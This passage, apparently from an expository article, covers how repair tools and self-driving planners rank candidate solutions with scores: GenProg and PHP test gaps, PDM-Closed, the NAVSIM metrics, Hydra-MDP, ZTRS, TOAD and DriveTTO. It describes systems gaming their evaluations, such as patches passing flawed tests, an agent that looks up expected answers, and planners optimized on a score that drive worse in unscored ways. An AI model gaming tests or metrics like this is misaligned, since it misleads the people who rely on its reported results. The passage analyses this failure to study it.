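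PatchDiff is similarly limited as a tie-breaker because it needs the programmer's own repair for comparison, which doesn't exist yet when the bug is new. A system could instead compare its candidates with each other and ask a person about the inputs on which they behave differently. The answers could rule out candidates, just as the user in the earlier example rules out reversing a list by giving one more case.

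### How far the comparison goes

Most repair tools are not designed to fool the tests. GenProg had no representation of what a test was for, and its wrong patches passed because the tests left gaps. Selecting patches that passed still exposed some surprising gaps. GenProg's test program for PHP used the patched copy of PHP to run the checking script. If a patch made PHP crash, the script could crash too, and the test program counted that as a pass. This was one reason only 29 of GenProg's 196 reported patches for PHP really passed.

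Ranking patches is harder when the agent can read the tests, as with the "compiler" that only looked up the expected answers. Such a program may also look simple, human-like or probable if the agent has learned that reviewers prefer such code. The experiments with GenProg, Prophet and the rankings by Yang and colleagues don't test a tie-breaker against a planner that adapts to it.

Mistakes also usually do less harm in software repair, because a programmer can read a patch before using it and remove it later if it causes trouble. A ranking that puts the correct patch first 64% of the time can save that programmer a lot of work. The same ranking would be far too unreliable for a system that acts on its first choice without review, especially if the action can't be undone. Some software mistakes can't be fully undone either. A project can restore the check that a bad patch removed from libtiff,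 but it can't take back data that an attacker has stolen in the meantime.

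## Driving systems that check trajectories and then rank them

A self-driving car has to choose its next movement several times a second, with nobody to review the choice. Many planning programs propose a set of *trajectories*, each giving the car's position and heading over the next few seconds, and simulate or predict how each would turn out. They filter for safety by giving a score of zero to trajectories that hit something or leave the road. The rest of the score is the tie-breaker among the remaining trajectories, and the programs nearly always take the highest-scoring one.

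### Fifteen proposals

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, built a planner of this kind called PDM-Closed. It starts from the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), an old formula for following the vehicle ahead:

acceleration = a · (1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)²)

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap to the vehicle ahead and s\* the safety margin. The constant a limits the acceleration, and δ sets how the acceleration tapers off near the target speed. A stationary car on an empty road accelerates at a, while a car at its target speed with a gap of s\* brakes at a.

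Any single target speed made the car too aggressive in some situations and too slow in others. PDM-Closed therefore tries five target speeds, from 20% to 100% of the speed limit, along three paths: the centre of the lane and one metre to either side. It simulates these 15 proposals for four seconds, assuming that everyone else keeps their current speed and direction. It then scores them for rule compliance, progress and comfort, and picks the best. If even the best proposal would lead to a collision within two seconds, the car makes an emergency stop.

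Dauner and colleagues tested it on nuPlan, a simulator based on 1,300 hours of recorded driving. The table gives scores out of 100 on 1,118 scenarios. The last column measures only how closely each planner's predictions matched the human driver's path.

| Planner | Driving, other cars react | Driving, other cars replay their recorded movements | Match with the human path |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM alone | 77 | 76 | 38 |
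| PlanCNN, the best learned driver | 72 | 73 | 64 |
| PDM-Open, the best learned predictor | 54 | 50 | 86 |
| PDM-Closed | 92 | 93 | 42 |
| The recorded human path | 80 | 94 | 100 |

PDM-Closed worked well even with fewer proposals. In reactive traffic, it scored 88 with three proposals (one speed, three paths) and 89 with five (five speeds, one path). These results somewhat overstate the planner's ability, because its scoring closely resembles nuPlan's own and the simulator gives it the exact position of everything.

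### Why matching the human path is a poor guide

Dauner and colleagues found that planners which matched the human path better tended to drive worse. Cutting the IDM planner's acceleration limit to a tenth raised its score for matching the human path from 38 to 48 but lowered its driving score in reactive traffic from 77 to 54. PDM-Open, a small neural network whose inputs include the centre of the lane and the car's own motion but no other road users, matched the human path best and drove badly.

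The matching test replays the recording whatever the planner predicts, so an error never changes the next situation. When the planner is driving, an error puts the car in a slightly different place, and the planner has to continue from there. In one scenario, PDM-Open's errors built up until the car left the road. The recorded human path scored 94 when the other cars also followed the recording, so human driving itself wasn't the problem.

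A planner could also easily raise its matching score without driving any differently. The simulated car uses only the first two seconds of each plan before the planner makes a new one. Dauner and colleagues used a network to make PDM-Closed's plans look more human after the first two seconds. The matching score doubled from 42 to 84, while the driving score stayed at 92. When they applied the same corrections from the start of the plan, the driving score fell to 58. An early version of this hybrid won the 2023 nuPlan competition, which counted both kinds of score.

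### The NAVSIM score

*NAVSIM* (2024) is a benchmark for planners that work from cameras and other sensors. Each planner proposes one four-second trajectory per scene, and a simulator carries it out while the other vehicles replay their recorded movements. The score comes from PDM-Closed:

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

- NC is 0 if the car causes a collision with another road user, ½ if it hits a static object, and 1 otherwise.
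- DAC is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area and 1 otherwise.
- EP is progress along the route, as a share of what PDM-Closed could safely achieve, up to a maximum of 1.
- TTC (time to collision) is 0 if the car, continuing straight at its current speed, would ever be too close to hitting something, and 1 otherwise.
- C is 1 if acceleration and jerk stay within comfortable limits and 0 otherwise.

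Suppose a car comes up behind a cyclist on a narrow street. It can follow the cyclist and make 50% of the possible progress, or pass with 30 centimetres to spare and make 90%, and both trajectories pass every check. Following scores (2.5 + 5 + 2)/12 = 0.79, and passing scores (4.5 + 5 + 2)/12 = 0.96. The score doesn't reflect the narrow gap, because a car travelling parallel to a cyclist isn't on course to hit anything. Reducing the weight on progress wouldn't change the choice unless it fell to zero, because the trajectories tie on everything else.

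The weights matter when the terms conflict. An uncomfortable trajectory outranks a comfortable one if it makes over 40 percentage points more progress. Failing the time-to-collision check lowers the score as much as making no progress at all, so that term works almost like a second filter. Because EP has a maximum, a trajectory scores no higher for going further than PDM-Closed would.

Developers usually compare planners by their average score over many scenes, which lets a planner make up for crashes with progress. The human drivers average 94.8, and *DriveTTO* (Rao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports a planner that averages 94.9. The planner scored lower than the humans on avoiding collisions (99.0 against 100) and staying on the road (99.4 against 100), but higher on progress (92.0 against 87.5). The humans' safety scores are perfect partly because the test leaves out scenes where the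 human driver scored below 80.

### Excusing what the human driver also did

Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, extended the score. *FPD-Drive* (2026) writes the new version as

EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·LK + 2·HC + 2·EC) / 16

The new multipliers check driving direction (DDC) and traffic lights (TLC). DDC is 1 if the car travels less than 2 metres the wrong way, ½ up to 6 metres, and 0 beyond that. LK stands for lane keeping, HC checks comfort together with the car's recent motion, and EC checks that successive plans are consistent.

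The extended score also ignores a violation if the human driver committed it in the same scene. *CLOVER* (2026) explains that the term is then set to 1. For example, if the human drove on the wrong side of the road to pass a parked lorry, a planner that did the same could score zero without this exception. The exception also covers mistakes in the map or the labels, which can make a normal manoeuvre look like a violation.

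This assumes that the human had a good reason or that the record is wrong. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the exception could hide real failures, because human driving is "not always a gold standard for safety." It also seems to cover the whole direction term, so if the human spent 7 metres on the wrong side, a planner that spent 40 metres there would still get full marks for direction. The rule therefore corrects wrongful rejections but may create false passes. A car on the road can't use it, because there is no recording of a human driving through the same situation.

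Cao and colleagues also introduced a harder test called navhard. It has 450 real scenes and 5,462 artificial ones, which show what the car would see if it had drifted from the human driver's path. A planner therefore has to recover from situations that the human avoided.

### Combining imitation with rules

Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Hydra-MDP*, describe the planner that won the first NAVSIM competition, against 142 other teams. They grouped 700,000 recorded trajectories into clusters and used the cluster centres as a fixed menu of up to 8,192 candidates. For each candidate, a neural network predicts how well it matches what a human would do (S_im) and how it would score on each NAVSIM term. The planner takes the trajectory with the highest total of

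w₁·log S_im + w₂·log S_NC + w₃·log S_DAC + w₄·log(5·S_TTC + 2·S_C + 5·S_EP)

The best weights were 0.01 to 0.1 for imitation, 0.1 to 1 for each of the two safety checks, and 1 to 10 for the last term.

The safety checks no longer act as a strict filter here, because the planner only predicts their results and can trade them against progress. Suppose w₂ is 0.3 and w₄ is 3, and two candidates pass the time-to-collision and comfort checks. The first has a 1% predicted chance of a collision and 60% progress, and the second has 10% and 62%. The higher collision risk lowers the second candidate's total by 0.029, but the extra progress adds 0.030, so the planner chooses the riskier trajectory.

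With 8,192 trajectories to choose from, a planner that only imitated people scored 80.9. Training it on the rules as well raised the score to 83.0, and tuning the weights raised it to 85.7, mostly because the car stayed on the road more often. *Hydra-MDP++* (2025), which describes the planner's successor, explains that imitation alone doesn't connect the planner's decisions closely enough to its surroundings, which leads to collisions and road departures.

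In *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained their planner, ZTRS, using only rule-based scores, without imitation. The table compares how ZTRS performed on ordinary scenes when trained in different ways.

| What the planner learned from | Extended score | Consistency of successive plans |
|---|---|---|
| The human's trajectory | 86.2 | 80.5 |
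| The top-scoring trajectory on the menu | 76.7 | 18.5 |
| The scores of all trajectories | 84.2 | 53.8 |
| The same, with a penalty for inconsistent plans | 85.3 | 77.2 |

Copying only the top-scoring trajectory worked worst. Many trajectories had high scores, so the top one was a poor example of what made them good. Learning from all the scores performed nearly as well as imitation on ordinary scenes. On navhard, ZTRS scored 45.5, compared with 41.7 for a similar planner trained partly on human demonstrations, although ZTRS made less progress. ZTRS still relies partly on people, because its menu also consists of clusters of recorded trajectories.

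### Larger menus and free search

ZTRS also directly tests the effect of menu size. Each pair of rows below compares the same trained planner choosing from its full menu and from a smaller one.

| Image network | Candidates | Ordinary scenes | Navhard |
|---|---|---|---|
| V2-99 | 16,384 | 85.3 | 43.4 |
| V2-99 | 8,192 | 82.0 | 45.5 |
| ViT-L | 16,384 | 86.2 | 38.8 |
| ViT-L | 8,192 | 84.3 | 45.0 |

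The larger set of candidate trajectories improved results on ordinary scenes but worsened them on navhard. The losses came entirely from navhard's artificial scenes, which are unlike anything in the planner's training data. This fits the earlier results for best-of-n sampling, where adding candidates helps until the scorer's mistakes start to determine which one is chosen.

Other planners search beyond a fixed set of candidate trajectories. *Test-Time Trajectory Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Xu, Zablocki and colleagues, 2026) presents TOAD, which starts from an existing planner's choice and samples 64 variations. It keeps the eight best, samples new variations around those, and repeats. Scorers trained on a fixed set ranked the trajectories in that set well but scored others inaccurately, and searching with them gave worse results than not searching.

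A scorer trained on freely generated trajectories did much better. With it, TOAD raised one planner's navhard score from 34.7 to 49.8 and the strongest planner's from 54.6 to 56.3. TOAD also penalizes departures from the original plan, because Xu and colleagues expected that a wider search would find trajectories that the scorer overrates.

Rao and colleagues added candidate trajectories to the pools of six planners. The best available trajectory improved, but the one that a single scorer picked got worse. In one scene, moving the requested endpoint by 5 centimetres changed the true score from 100 to 0. The full version of their program, DriveTTO, therefore makes its later changes to a plan only if two separately trained scorers both predict an improvement. This reduced the share of scenes with a score of zero from 1.63% to 1.13%. It fixed about half of the original failures, which implies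 that it also caused new ones in roughly 0.3% of scenes.

### What happens when planners train on the score

*When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) looks for bad driving that the original NAVSIM score misses. The score gives no weight to driving direction, so the team built 42 pairs of trajectories that were nearly identical on every scored term. In each pair, one car drove the wrong way, for an average of 8.8 metres, but the average difference in score was about 0.00002.

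Some planners got worse in unscored ways when developers trained them to raise the score. Reinforcement learning raised the score of the smaller version of a planner called ReCogDrive from 0.863 to 0.905, but its direction compliance fell from 0.980 to 0.967, its lane keeping fell from 0.860 to 0.802, and its planned paths wobbled more than three times as much. The wobbling barely lowered the score because NAVSIM scores the car's simulated motion, and the simulated controller smooths out much of the wobble.

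Zhu and colleagues then changed how the car carried out its plans in 288 difficult scenes. The planners made a new plan every half second, and the car either followed it through the usual controller or moved exactly as planned. The table shows how much optimization changed the score in each case.

| Planner | With the controller | Moving exactly as planned |
|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive (smaller version) | +0.218 | −0.236 |
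| Qwen-Drive | +0.136 | −0.388 |
| NoRD | +0.186 | +0.156 |
| TOAD | +0.073 | +0.093 |

Training increased Qwen-Drive's road departures from 26 to 111 when the car moved exactly as planned, but reduced them from 66 to 27 with the controller.

The two planners that improved in both cases stay close to a trusted set of plans. NoRD picks from a fixed list based on human driving, and TOAD searches near an existing planner's choice. NoRD also improved on direction and lane keeping. This evidence is only suggestive because NoRD started from a much lower score and had more room to improve.

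The score can also produce ties. In 274 of navhard's 450 real scenes, the planner DiffusionDrive v2 had several candidates that shared the top score but wobbled by different amounts. The comfort term rarely separates such candidates, since trajectories failed it in only 0.14% of Zhu and colleagues' evaluations.

### What a small menu can and cannot prevent

PDM-Closed, which chooses from a small set of candidate trajectories, still led the navhard leaderboard in March 2026. It scored 56.6, ahead of the best learned planner at 54.5, but it was given the exact positions of everything around it. Rao and colleagues later reached 57.1 without that advantage.

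*Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (2024) tested planners on rare events such as jaywalking and blocked lanes. PDM-Closed had the best overall score, but it was only 42, compared with 92 on the standard nuPlan scenarios. It got past a parked car in only the easiest of ten scenarios, which had no oncoming traffic. With jaywalkers it did worse than IDM alone, and in one scenario it avoided pedestrians by swerving around them at high speed.

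PDM-Closed has too few options for getting around the parked cars. It can't change lanes, and moving one metre to the side is rarely enough. The swerve shows that an extreme choice can be alarming even when all 15 proposals are ordinary. Driving within the speed limit and within a metre of the lane's centre is usually safe, but not when people are crossing the road.

A small, fixed set of proposals limits the damage that a bad score can do. An engineer can check PDM-Closed's 15 combinations and know that none has a target speed above the limit or a planned path into oncoming traffic on a normal road, however they are scored. But a fixed set doesn't limit how often the planner picks a bad proposal. In best-of-n sampling, a rare bad plan usually isn't among the candidates. A fixed proposal is always available, so if it scores highest in some dangerous situation, the planner will choose it whenever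 that situation occurs.
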